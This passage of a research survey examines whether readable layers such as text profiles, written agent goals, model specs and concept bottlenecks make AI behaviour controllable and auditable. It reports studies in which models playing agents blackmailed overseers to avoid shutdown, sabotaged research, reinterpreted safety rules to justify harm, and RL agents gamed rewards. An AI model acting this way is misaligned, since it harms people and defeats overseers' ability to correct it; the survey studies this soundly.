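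The profile stated the request clearly, but the reader lacked information about the films, which caused much of this weakness. When Zhou and colleagues added to each film's description whether the film matched the request, the average effect of asking to avoid a content warning grew from 0.017 to 0.172.

With an embedding model as the reader, asking for less of a topic produced more of it, raising the AUC by 0.047. This is probably because mentioning a topic, even to reject it, makes a profile more similar to films about that topic. LangPTune starts from the same embedding model but trains it further.

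*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026) reports a more complete failure. They reran a 2024 system in which a language model reads a user's profile and information about a film, then predicts the user's rating. Changing the profile from a fan of romantic comedies to a fan of crime thrillers raised the predicted ratings of romance, action and crime films by about the same amount. Crime films' share of the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%, a change within chance. They also altered the network's internal activations directly, until a simple classifier predicted from them with certainty that the user preferred crime. Crime films still moved by no more than 0.2 places out of 330.

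The profile was the recommender's only information about the user, and the recommender used it mainly to estimate how generously the user rated films. Mamie and van den Bergh attribute this to the training objective. Every training example was a film the user had chosen and reviewed, so the model could do well by combining the user's usual rating with the film's, without learning which films suit which users. When it also had the films' descriptions, the recommender did no better than chance at picking out a film the user had watched from 99 others, while a conventional system trained to rank films did much better.

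*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to that diagnosis. The system it describes is trained to match text profiles to the user representations of conventional recommenders. Adding a genre to a profile raises that genre's share of the top 20 recommendations, and removing it lowers the share, though the size of the effect varies by genre. Rewriting "enjoys horror" as "dislikes horror" reliably lowered the genre's share only in a version whose training profiles included dislikes. This system differs from the previous one in too many ways to prove that the training objective made the difference, but the results show that a model that reads profiles has to learn to respond to the kinds of edits people will make.

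Editable profiles are already in wide use. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's system for Instagram and Facebook, which shows people a list of their inferred interests and lets them add or suppress entries. Users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without personal interest. Viewing records alone may not reveal that lack of interest.

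When Instagram users added interests, they got a matching video the same day for an average of 79.6% of those interests. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway. In a randomized experiment using a slightly narrower measure, switching off the parts of the system that promote added interests lowered the share by 33.5 percentage points, so adding interests clearly affected which videos users got.

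The list is not a bottleneck, however, because the ordinary recommender keeps learning from behavior and still supplies much of what people see. The list is also incomplete. The system matched only 54.4% of the events in users' histories to any interest it retained. Requiring at least three supporting events for each interest made the list more accurate but less complete. Measured against a profile written by a language model, precision rose from 69.9% to 77.4%, but the share of that profile's interests the list recovered fell from 46.2% to 28.7%.

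### Preferences that resist wording

None of these methods can help with a preference that nobody can put into words. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that tries to recover preferences that instructions omit. In one case, a person guides a robot that has been told to "throw away the can". The robot goes straight past a shirt on the floor but detours around a drill, and the instruction doesn't explain the difference. The method looks for such differences and asks GPT-4 which hidden preference could explain them. If GPT-4 is too uncertain, the robot asks the person. Here the answer was to avoid electronics, and the robot then also avoided a laptop, which was not in its training demonstrations.

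The preferences in Peng and colleagues' experiments, such as "avoid electronics", were unstated, but people could state them easily when asked. In their study of 12 people, participants found describing a preference less effortful and less frustrating than picking out the relevant features from a list. They present their method partly as a response to preferences that are "inexpressible through natural language", but the method has to turn its guess into a phrase before the robot can use it, so it would be of little use for a preference that can't be put into words.

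LangPTune's losses aren't evidence of preferences that can't be put into words either, because the version without a profile step also read text, so whatever the profiles lost was already in words. Öncel and colleagues provide a better test by comparing against recommenders that learn from patterns in what people choose and use no text. Going through a written profile lowered ranking scores by 3–6% for films but by 9–32% for music, depending on the recommender. Part of that gap may come from taste in sound that people can't easily describe, but it may also come from a model that describes audio poorly, or from facts about who listens to what that no description of a song would contain.

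## Does writing an AI's goals in English settle what it will pursue?

A designer can write an AI's goals in English from the start, which avoids having to put learned preferences into words. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents are much easier to align than systems that learn their goals from reward. A language agent, in their sense, is a program that stores its goals, beliefs, plans and observations as ordinary sentences and repeatedly uses a language model to decide what to do about them.

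Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that researchers built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a written backstory that includes its goals. The program records what the inhabitant observes, picks out relevant memories, and has the model write a daily plan and revise it as things happen. One inhabitant woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

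The argument rests on four premises:

1. The agent's goals, beliefs and plans are sentences in its memory.
2. The program makes those sentences guide the agent's actions as desires and beliefs guide a person's.
3. The language model has enough common sense to take a goal as its author meant it, even in unfamiliar situations.
4. The model has no goals of its own that it could secretly pursue through the agent.

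If all four hold, people can set a goal by stating it and check it by reading it. In one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent that earned reward for opening chests kept collecting keys it didn't need. A language agent that knows its goal is to open chests, and that keys are only a means, should stop collecting them once it has enough. If color and shape always go together in training, someone can tell the agent which one matters.

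To illustrate the stakes, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an earlier estimate of about a 10% chance that humans catastrophically lose control of a human-level AI, if one is built. Their adjustments for language agents lower it to 0.05%, or to 1.9% on more modest assumptions. An agent that does what its text says will also follow malicious text, and in a later reply to a critic, Kirk-Giannini stressed that their claim covers only loss of control, not deliberate misuse.

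### Objections to the premises

A language agent draws on more than the sentences in its memory. One reader asked how much of a person's beliefs and desires text can capture, given that people also carry them in their brains. A language agent has something similar in its model's weights, which hold whatever the model learned in training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to struggle with tasks that need know-how, and suggest adding modules that learn narrow skills from reward. Such modules could bring back learned goals that appear nowhere in the text.

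Another objector imagined an agent whose program treats every stored task as an order to do the opposite. The reply was that an agent's architecture determines what its text does, so anyone who knows the architecture can interpret the text fairly easily. That is a good answer for the program around the model, which people wrote and can inspect, but it doesn't cover the model itself, because nobody can tell from code how the model will handle a sentence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model's workings are opaque, but point out that human reasons also depend on neurons nobody can interpret. The comparison is reassuring only if models turn sentences into actions much as people do, which is an empirical question.

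The premise about common sense moves the problem of misgeneralization from the agent to the language model. In the essay's own example, OpenAI trained InstructGPT to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but the model also explained how to steal without getting caught. If a language model can learn the wrong goal, that goal can also affect how it interprets someone else's sentence.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend the last premise most fully. They argue that the model doesn't know its outputs drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. Its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could carry out a long-term plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. A second model could also grade each plan for danger before the agent acts.

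A critic objected that developers would train models specifically to act as agents, which could put goals into the weights. The reply was that such a model, left to itself, is a different design from the one the essay defends. But developers went on to build that design. Current models learn to use tools in training, and their prompts usually describe their role, so we can no longer argue that they are safe because they don't know their role. The point about notes also applies only to hidden plans that a model pursues across many calls. A tendency that operates afresh in every call needs no memory.

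### What the underlying model brings

Tests of "agentic misalignment" show such tendencies. A model plays an AI agent with a stated goal, learns from a company's emails that it faces shutdown or replacement, and has a chance to respond harmfully. In one scenario, the agent's goal is to serve American interests, and the emails reveal that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that a shutdown would stop them from serving the goal.

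In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for crimes. After further training on conversations in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas, the rate fell to about 1%. The tests and the goals written in them were the same, so the change must have come from the weights. In a variant of the sabotage test, the model also behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, although the name has no bearing on the goal.

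Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on expectations from its original training when safety training doesn't cover a situation, and that many of those expectations come from science fiction about AI. Their evidence is that training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other situations they tested.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose constraints such as "do not harm humans", but somebody has to think of them. A defender of language agents could say the written goal was incomplete without such a constraint, though a person who approved "serve American interests" could not have known from those words that the agent might resort to blackmail.

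### Documents that shape weights

Developers also write principles for their models at much greater length. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which it calls a "north star" for intended behavior, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. The main training methods do not work by having the model look things up in such a document.

In Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method, a language model judges responses against written principles, and developers train on the resulting labels. The model in training never receives the principles themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the text more directly:

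1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data.
2. They put the relevant safety policy in the prompt and have a model reason about it and answer.
3. They delete the policy from the prompt, keep the reasoning and answers that a policy-aware grader rates well, and train the model on those.
4. They continue with reinforcement learning, using a grader that can see the policy.

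By the end of training, the model can recall the policy without having it in its context. In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded request for untraceable ways to pay for a pornographic site. The model decodes the request, writes "Let's check the policy", recalls the policy from its weights, and refuses.

According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic's more recent training begins with synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that live up to it. It then uses conversations that apply the constitution to hard questions, followed by reinforcement learning in varied settings.

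| Arrangement | What reaches the model in training | Is the text present when the model acts? | Effect of a later edit to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Labels based on the principles | No | None until retraining |
| Deliberative alignment | Reasoning that cites the policy | No, the model recalls it | None until retraining |
| Training on documents about a constitution | Discussion of the principles and their reasons | No | None until retraining |
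| Language agent | Nothing specific to the agent's goal | Yes | Immediate, as far as the model follows the text |

Text can be a bottleneck only if the model consults it when it acts. A document used in training is one of many influences on the model's weights, and the others affect behavior independently of it. Correcting the document also doesn't change a model already in use. A developer can train a model on a set of principles and also put them in its prompt, but how the model interprets them still depends on its trained weights.

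Deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a policy, leaves some earlier influences on the model's behavior in place. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used this method to train six student models that had no reasoning training, with seven reasoning models as teachers. The students still gave harmful answers to some adversarial prompts, though for a sizable share of those prompts, most of the eight answers they sampled were safe. Internally, the harmful answers resembled the original student model's answers more than the safe ones did. Picking the least similar of the eight answers cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, but somewhat lowered performance in mathematics and general knowledge. Some of this pattern is expected, because training taught the students to refuse and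 refusals will tend to look unlike the original model's answers. The results still show that learning to reason about a policy had not fully replaced the students' earlier behavior.

### How closely models follow their documents

OpenAI's models scored fairly high in the company's own test of whether they follow its Model Spec. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Spec. In one, a developer instructs the model to always answer with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a seven-point scale, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Most of the prompts are simple, everyday requests, and none are adversarial.

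An earlier audit, *SpecEval* (2025), found that Anthropic's models followed their developer's document more closely than other developers' models followed theirs, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84% adherence. *SpecEval* proposes as a minimum standard that a developer's models should satisfy its document when the developer's own model is the judge.

Models follow written rules less reliably under pressure. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, wrote four test questions for each rule in several published rulebooks, ranging from a direct request to an adversarial one. They classed a rule as a hard constraint if it used "must", "shall" or "may not". GPT-4o violated OpenAI's hard constraints on 58 of 160 questions and broke 70.7% of those rules at least once. On Anthropic's constitution, Claude Haiku 4.5 had no violations in 88 questions and a Claude Sonnet model had 3 in 87.

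These violation rates are uncertain. The main judge was a Claude model. When Rhodes and Singer had models from two other companies re-score a sample, GPT-4o's violation rate was 22.5% with one and 42.5% with the other. Turning prose into separate rules also tended to drop qualifications, which inflates the rates. The ranking of models hardly changed between judges.

Rhodes and Singer also tested each model on the other company's document, along with models from companies that had written neither. Every model scored higher on Anthropic's constitution, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so by 12.3 points. After they subtracted this difference in difficulty, the advantage on a developer's own document was 3.8 and 2.5 points for the Claude models and −2.7 for GPT-4o, none distinguishable from zero. A model can evidently match a document that played no part in its training, so a high compliance score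 is poor evidence that the document governs the model's behavior.

GPT-4o is an awkward test case because it came out sixteen months before the version of the Model Spec that Rhodes and Singer used. They therefore added GPT-5.5, which came out four months after that version. On a matched set of questions, GPT-5.5 violated 31.7% of the hard constraints, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o and 22.0% and 23.2% for the two Claude models.

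GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes between evidence from a model's behavior and evidence about the process its developer followed, and finds significant gaps in what is available. When a document can affect a model only through training, outsiders need evidence about the developer's process to know whether the text had any influence.

### Wording that allows several readings

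Sometimes no behavior can satisfy the text. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) split the Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model look for conflicts between rules of equal authority. One rule requires the model to leave alone any part of a user's text that the user didn't ask to change, and another requires that code meant for use should run. If someone asks only for explanatory comments on a program that contains a syntax error, the model has to break one of these rules. The search produced 13 candidate conflicts, of which the researchers confirmed five. That is few for such a long document, though the search may have missed others.

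Vagueness seems to be the more common problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values, and gave them to twelve models. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000. The researchers then had three models judge whether five OpenAI models' responses complied with the Model Spec. All five failed on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most with one another and on 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Xie and colleagues caution that disagreement can also come from differences in training, so it doesn't prove that the text is at fault.

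The judges' disagreements are better evidence, since all three had the same responses and the full document. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%, and o3 35.5%. Their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the curriculum because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to interpretation rather than carelessness.

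Guo and Wolfe ran into the same difficulty. They write that a grader should in theory need only the Model Spec, but grading was more accurate when each prompt came with a short note on what compliance meant in that case. This is a problem for the stricter test of a bottleneck, which requires that behavior depend only on a text's ordinary meaning. When competent readers interpret the same sentence differently, an auditor can't tell hidden content from a legitimate reading that the auditor hadn't thought of.

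### Do reasons help?

One response to ambiguity is to explain what a rule is for. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic explains most of what it asks of Claude. It wants Claude to understand the reasons well enough to work out the rules itself and to act well in situations the rules don't cover.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested the idea with an ambiguity much like the one in CoinRun. They first trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations expressing these preferences, which fitted either value. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second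 took more pro-American positions on political questions. The reasons given in the documents determined which value each copy learned.

The method also reduced agentic misalignment. Training on documents about a specification, and then on ordinary conversations that applied it, cut misbehavior from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. A comparison method based on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment reduced it only to 48% and 14%, though with much more conversation data it caught up on the second model.

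Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave, in scenarios similar to the tests, lowered its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The advice conversations resembled the tests far less but did better still, with a small fraction of the data. In the last step of producing them, Claude rewrote each response with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

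In a separate experiment, combining documents about the constitution with stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. All these results come from a limited set of scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior elsewhere.

More detailed rules can help too. Li and colleagues tested five rules alone, with explanations, and with enough subrules to match the explanations in length. Both additions reduced misbehavior, but they differed more in how often a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. One model did this 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules, and 2% with explanations.

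Models can also learn a document without fully adopting it. Among Kutasov and colleagues' experimental models, those whose answers to open questions about values were closer to the constitution also blackmailed less, so a model's stated values are some evidence of how it behaves. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests.

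## Does a readable layer help people find a wrongly learned goal?

The clearest case of a readable layer exposing something an agent had wrongly learned comes from Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) adapted concept bottleneck models to agents that learn from reward. Their readable layer is made of named objects and relations instead of prose, but it has the same purpose.

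### The Pong agent

The agent gets from the screen to an action in three stages:

1. An object detector turns each frame into a list of objects, such as the ball and the two paddles, with properties such as position and size.
2. Functions written by people compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
3. A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about these relations, picks the action. In a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right if its horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

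Neural networks are easier to train on reward than trees are. Delfosse and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose actions from the relations, then built a tree that imitates the network's choices.

The tree for Pong depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and hardly at all on the ball. This led the researchers to examine the opponent, and they found that the game makes it follow the ball's height with a small delay. In a sample of every tenth frame from 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a Pearson correlation of 99.6% and a Spearman (rank) correlation of 99.5%. An agent could therefore play well by lining up with the opponent. The opponent's paddle may have been a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

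To check this, the researchers hid the opponent but left it playing. The readable agent fell to the level of random play, and so did ordinary agents that learn directly from pixels. Nobody had noticed this weakness, partly because heat maps of the ordinary agents had looked reassuring. A heat map marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's choice, and these maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of a sensible player. They showed that the opponent affected the agents' choices but not what the agents used it for.

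To repair the agent, the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects, removed some features they considered irrelevant, such as color, and trained the agent again. The new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In the ordinary game, it won by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 before the repair, so the problem had not been apparent from the score.

The readable agent had learned the same shortcut as the opaque ones, so the layer revealed the fault but did not prevent it. The layer also helped show which test to run, because the Pong tree showed that the agent relied on the opponent. In CoinRun, somebody had to think of moving the coin without such a clue.

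Delfosse and colleagues compare the fault to the one in CoinRun, but they differ in a way that matters for auditing goals. The CoinRun agent kept its skills, whereas the Pong agents could no longer return the ball because they had learned to rely on the wrong cue for its position. The tree also lists conditions and actions rather than a goal, so a person has to work out what they are for.

### Repairs that needed a new reward

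In Kangaroo, another Atari game, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more points in total. Delfosse and colleagues class this as an ill-defined reward, since the agents had learned the behavior that was actually rewarded. Deleting an object would not have helped, so the researchers added a reward for moving toward the joey. The revised agent then completed the level every time.

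Anyone watching the game could have seen that the kangaroo was not climbing, so the tree mattered less for finding this fault than it did in Pong. The named objects were more useful for the repair, because the researchers could write the new reward in terms of the kangaroo's position and the direction she had to go.

A reward that people can read may still have effects they don't expect. In the skiing game, the researchers first added a reward based on the player's distance from the next two flags, to encourage the agent to pass between them. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

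### How far the Pong result extends

The Pong agent had an almost perfect object detector, because the software read the objects' positions from the game's memory. Delfosse and colleagues also simulated a worse detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. Agents learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo, but these agents used neural networks, not trees, to choose actions.

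The researchers also chose the concepts by hand. Their list of objects can't represent a maze, for example, which an agent needs to do in Ms. Pac-Man. An agent confined to such a list can't rely on anything outside it, so it may not reproduce a fault that an opaque agent has. The Pong tree was informative about opaque agents only because both kinds of agent could see the opponent and came to depend on seeing it.

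Later work from the same group found similar weaknesses in many other games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues changed Atari games in ways that should mostly make them easier, such as stopping all the cars in a road-crossing game. About 130 people each practiced one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and changed versions. Their average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. The agents usually did worse on the changed versions, and even IMPALA, the most robust of those that learned from pixels, lost more than half its performance in 10 games.

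Agents with decision trees lost the least performance, about 20% overall. Color changes barely affected them, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops. Readable structure seems to make agents somewhat more robust without stopping them from learning shortcuts.

*AnyBottle* (2026) trains a concept layer to imitate an existing opaque model and uses an automated agent to name the concepts. The paper warns that if the opaque model relies on a shortcut, a faithful concept layer may reproduce the shortcut without exposing it. In Pong, reproducing the shortcut did expose it, because "enemy" was one of the named objects and the researchers wondered why it mattered so much. An automatically chosen name might not prompt the same question, and the paper recommends that people review the names before relying on them for important decisions.

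### Catching mistakes with a transparent model

The people who read the Pong tree had built the system. Experiments with other people suggest that seeing how a model works can help or hurt, depending on the task.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that adds up a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom. Some participants could see these amounts, while others saw only the model's predictions, which were the same either way.

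Seeing the amounts used in a two-feature model of apartment prices made people better at guessing its predictions but worse at correcting a serious mistake. The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the amounts stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

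The third experiment, with 1,000 people, found no such difference. Its participants had estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model. The difference reappeared in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, but went away when a message pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment itself.

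The cause of the mistake, the model's price of $350,000 per bathroom, was visible to everyone who could see the model. The researchers had used that number to design a case where the model would fail, while the participants were trying to price an apartment. An auditor is more like the researchers, which is encouraging for bottlenecks, but a user who glances at a rule or profile while doing something else is more like the participants.

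A short list of concepts gave better results in some conditions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with 705 people. 363 judged whether emails were fraudulent, and 342 tried to tell apart two species of sparrow. The model was wrong about two of the ten items each person saw. On the emails it got wrong, people who saw its verdict along with six concepts, such as "time pressure", were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict. On the birds it got wrong, showing the concepts made no significant difference.

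Another group could also switch concepts on or off and see whether the verdict changed. With emails, they changed 22% of the concepts the model had detected wrongly and 9% of those it had detected correctly. With birds, the figures were 33% and 5%. They were fairly good at choosing what to change but left most of the errors uncorrected, and about a third of them never changed anything. Without those people, the group's accuracy on birds was 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the verdict. The people who used the controls may have been trying harder, which could explain some of that gain. On emails, the same exclusion made no difference.

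The Pong agent located every object correctly but relied on the wrong one, whereas these errors were about what the model had detected in a particular email or photograph. To find a fault like the Pong agent's without a readable tree, a person has to learn how much each concept matters, usually by changing concepts and watching what happens. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that lay people with an accurate model mostly explored this way and gradually got better at recalling the concepts. But the paper cautions that repeated probing may not be practical, or even occur to every user.

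Researchers can also tell people what to look for. In the user study for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), researchers told participants that readable models still pick up shortcuts, such as recognizing wolves by the snow behind them, and asked them to mark suspicious concepts for removal. The researchers had added some irrelevant concepts to one model's list. This is a reasonable way to test removal, but a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

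### Noticing what a text leaves out

Written reasoning is closer to the output of a natural-language bottleneck. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one chain of thought in which a model judged whether the behavior in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. Some chains were sound, and the researchers had put a fault in each of the others.

| Fault in the reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
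|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

This is a problem for auditing goals because the fault in "reach the right-hand end" is an omission. The comparison is not exact, since some readers may have thought the missing steps in Park and colleagues' chains were too obvious to state.

In the study, people who agreed with the model's verdict were somewhat less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29), but this doesn't show that agreement made them less careful. If agreement did make people less careful, goal misgeneralization would be especially hard to catch from text, because readers would have no reason to disagree with the system's behavior in training.

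Tone also affected how often readers reported errors. They did so 40.5% of the time when the reasoning used confident words such as "definitely", and 50.4% when it used words such as "might". Their stated trust in the model hardly differed. A writer component that expresses its conclusions confidently could therefore make its mistakes harder to find.

Readers may also misjudge which parts of a text the system is using. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from models' solutions to grade-school math problems and checked whether a later sentence changed. They then gave 80 people 50 questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences had changed a later one when deleted. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The most popular answer was right for only 40% of the questions,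 and people who spent longer on a question did no better.

This test measures something slightly different from understanding the reasoning. In the paper's example, the later sentence is that each sprint is 60 meters, and the correct choice is a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Another earlier sentence gives the distance, but deleting it made no difference because the model could still read the distance in the original problem. A reader who chose that sentence would have been wrong about what made the model write the later one, but might have understood the arithmetic. Scores also depended on the model, from 20.9% for Qwen3-32B to 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Even so, the results are a reason to test which statements a system acts on by changing them, since people can't reliably tell by reading.

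Long texts are even harder to check. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people described long chains of thought as repetitive and badly structured, and they resorted to web searches and their own knowledge to check individual steps. A one-line statement of a goal, or a short profile like the ones people used to guess film choices, avoids most of these problems. But people can't use a web search to find out what goal a system has learned.

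### When explanations earn too much trust

An explanation can also make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates difficult exam problems in math, physics and chemistry, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each person saw eight problems and one of five kinds of explanation.

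| What people saw besides the answer | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this better for the one-sided argument than for the reasoning, which led people to accept more correct answers but no more wrong ones. With only 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

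The larger difference was in how helpful people found the explanations. In 83.0% of cases, people who saw the one-sided argument said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the model's own reasoning. But a different model had written the argument afterward to defend the answer, so the AI could not have used it to reach that answer. If developers ask people which texts best explain a system's behavior and train the writer on their responses, they may well reward the rationalizations that Leike and colleagues warned about.

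People can also place undeserved trust in the system being explained. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people used various tools to check an AI's answers. They missed more errors when a language model explained the answer and recommended a decision. They trusted this explanation no more than alternatives such as a PDF, but they trusted the AI that had written the answers more. This may be because they had accepted more of its answers and so thought it more accurate.

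Park and colleagues found a related pattern when people rated their trust in the model on a seven-point scale. Those who missed an error gave an average rating of 3.12, almost the same as the 3.23 from people who had read sound reasoning. Those who caught an error gave an average of 1.99.

But explanations don't always raise trust. Bogani and colleagues found that, compared with people who saw only the model's verdicts, people who changed concepts were slightly less inclined to agree that it could outperform a novice. Changing concepts may have shown them how often the model misread an email or a bird.

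Some of these studies also suggest ways to help readers. In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. In another study, the warning about unusual apartments removed the disadvantage of a transparent model. Readers of a written goal might similarly be given a second text arguing that the goal is wrong, or be asked to list what the task requires before reading what the system has learned.

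Another AI model could do some of the checking, but models have trouble with omissions too. Park and colleagues tested six models, which caught 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of omissions. Prompting specifically for missing premises raised detection of omissions to 90%, but the checker then also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning chains.

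## How does extra information get into human-readable concepts?

Checking a readable layer for omissions is hard, and it is harder when the layer's contents don't mean what they appear to mean. In a concept bottleneck model, the readable layer is a fixed list of named concepts, each with a number that can carry information the name doesn't cover. Because the list is fixed, researchers can measure this leakage more precisely than in free prose.

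### How concept bottleneck models learn

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. An encoder, g, turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a list of activations ĉ, one number per concept. A head, f, then computes the answer from the activations alone. Each training example comes with the correct answer, y, and the true value of every concept, c. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) introduced three ways to train the two parts:

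| Training | What the encoder learns to produce | What the head learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The true concepts | The true concepts |
| Sequential | The true concepts | The activations of the finished encoder |
| Joint | Activations that match the true concepts and also help the head | The encoder's activations as they change |

Joint training minimizes

λ · L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y)

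L_c is the penalty for wrong concepts, L_y is the penalty for wrong answers, and λ sets the weight on L_c. At λ = 0, nothing in training makes the activations match the concepts they are named after, so the model is an ordinary opaque network.

The 2020 paper tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, where the model graded arthritis, and on 11,788 photographs of birds, where it identified the species from traits such as wing color. For joint training on the birds, the researchers chose λ = 0.01, which gave the most accurate answers while keeping concept accuracy high. The resulting model misjudged 3.1% of concepts, compared with 3.4% for independent and sequential training, so its concept accuracy gave no cause for concern.

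The main attraction of a concept bottleneck model is that a person can correct its concepts, which should improve its answers. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues tested this in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), using images of fictional robots whose type depends on their body parts. An opaque network classified 88% of them correctly. A concept bottleneck model with the right list of concepts classified 84.5% correctly on its own and 92.0% after the researchers corrected its concepts. They point out that some automated decision software has the same structure. A language model answers a fixed set of questions, and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an AI agent may take its next action.

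### A worked example

Suppose two concepts, c1 and c2, are independent fair coin flips, and the answer y is 1 if at least one of them is 1 (y = c1 OR c2). The answer is 1 three-quarters of the time, so its entropy H(y), the uncertainty about it before either concept is known, is 0.811 bits. If c1 is 1, y must be 1, but if c1 is 0, y equals c2 and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. These cases are equally likely, so the remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, and the true c1 carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about y.

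Now suppose the encoder produces these activations for c1:

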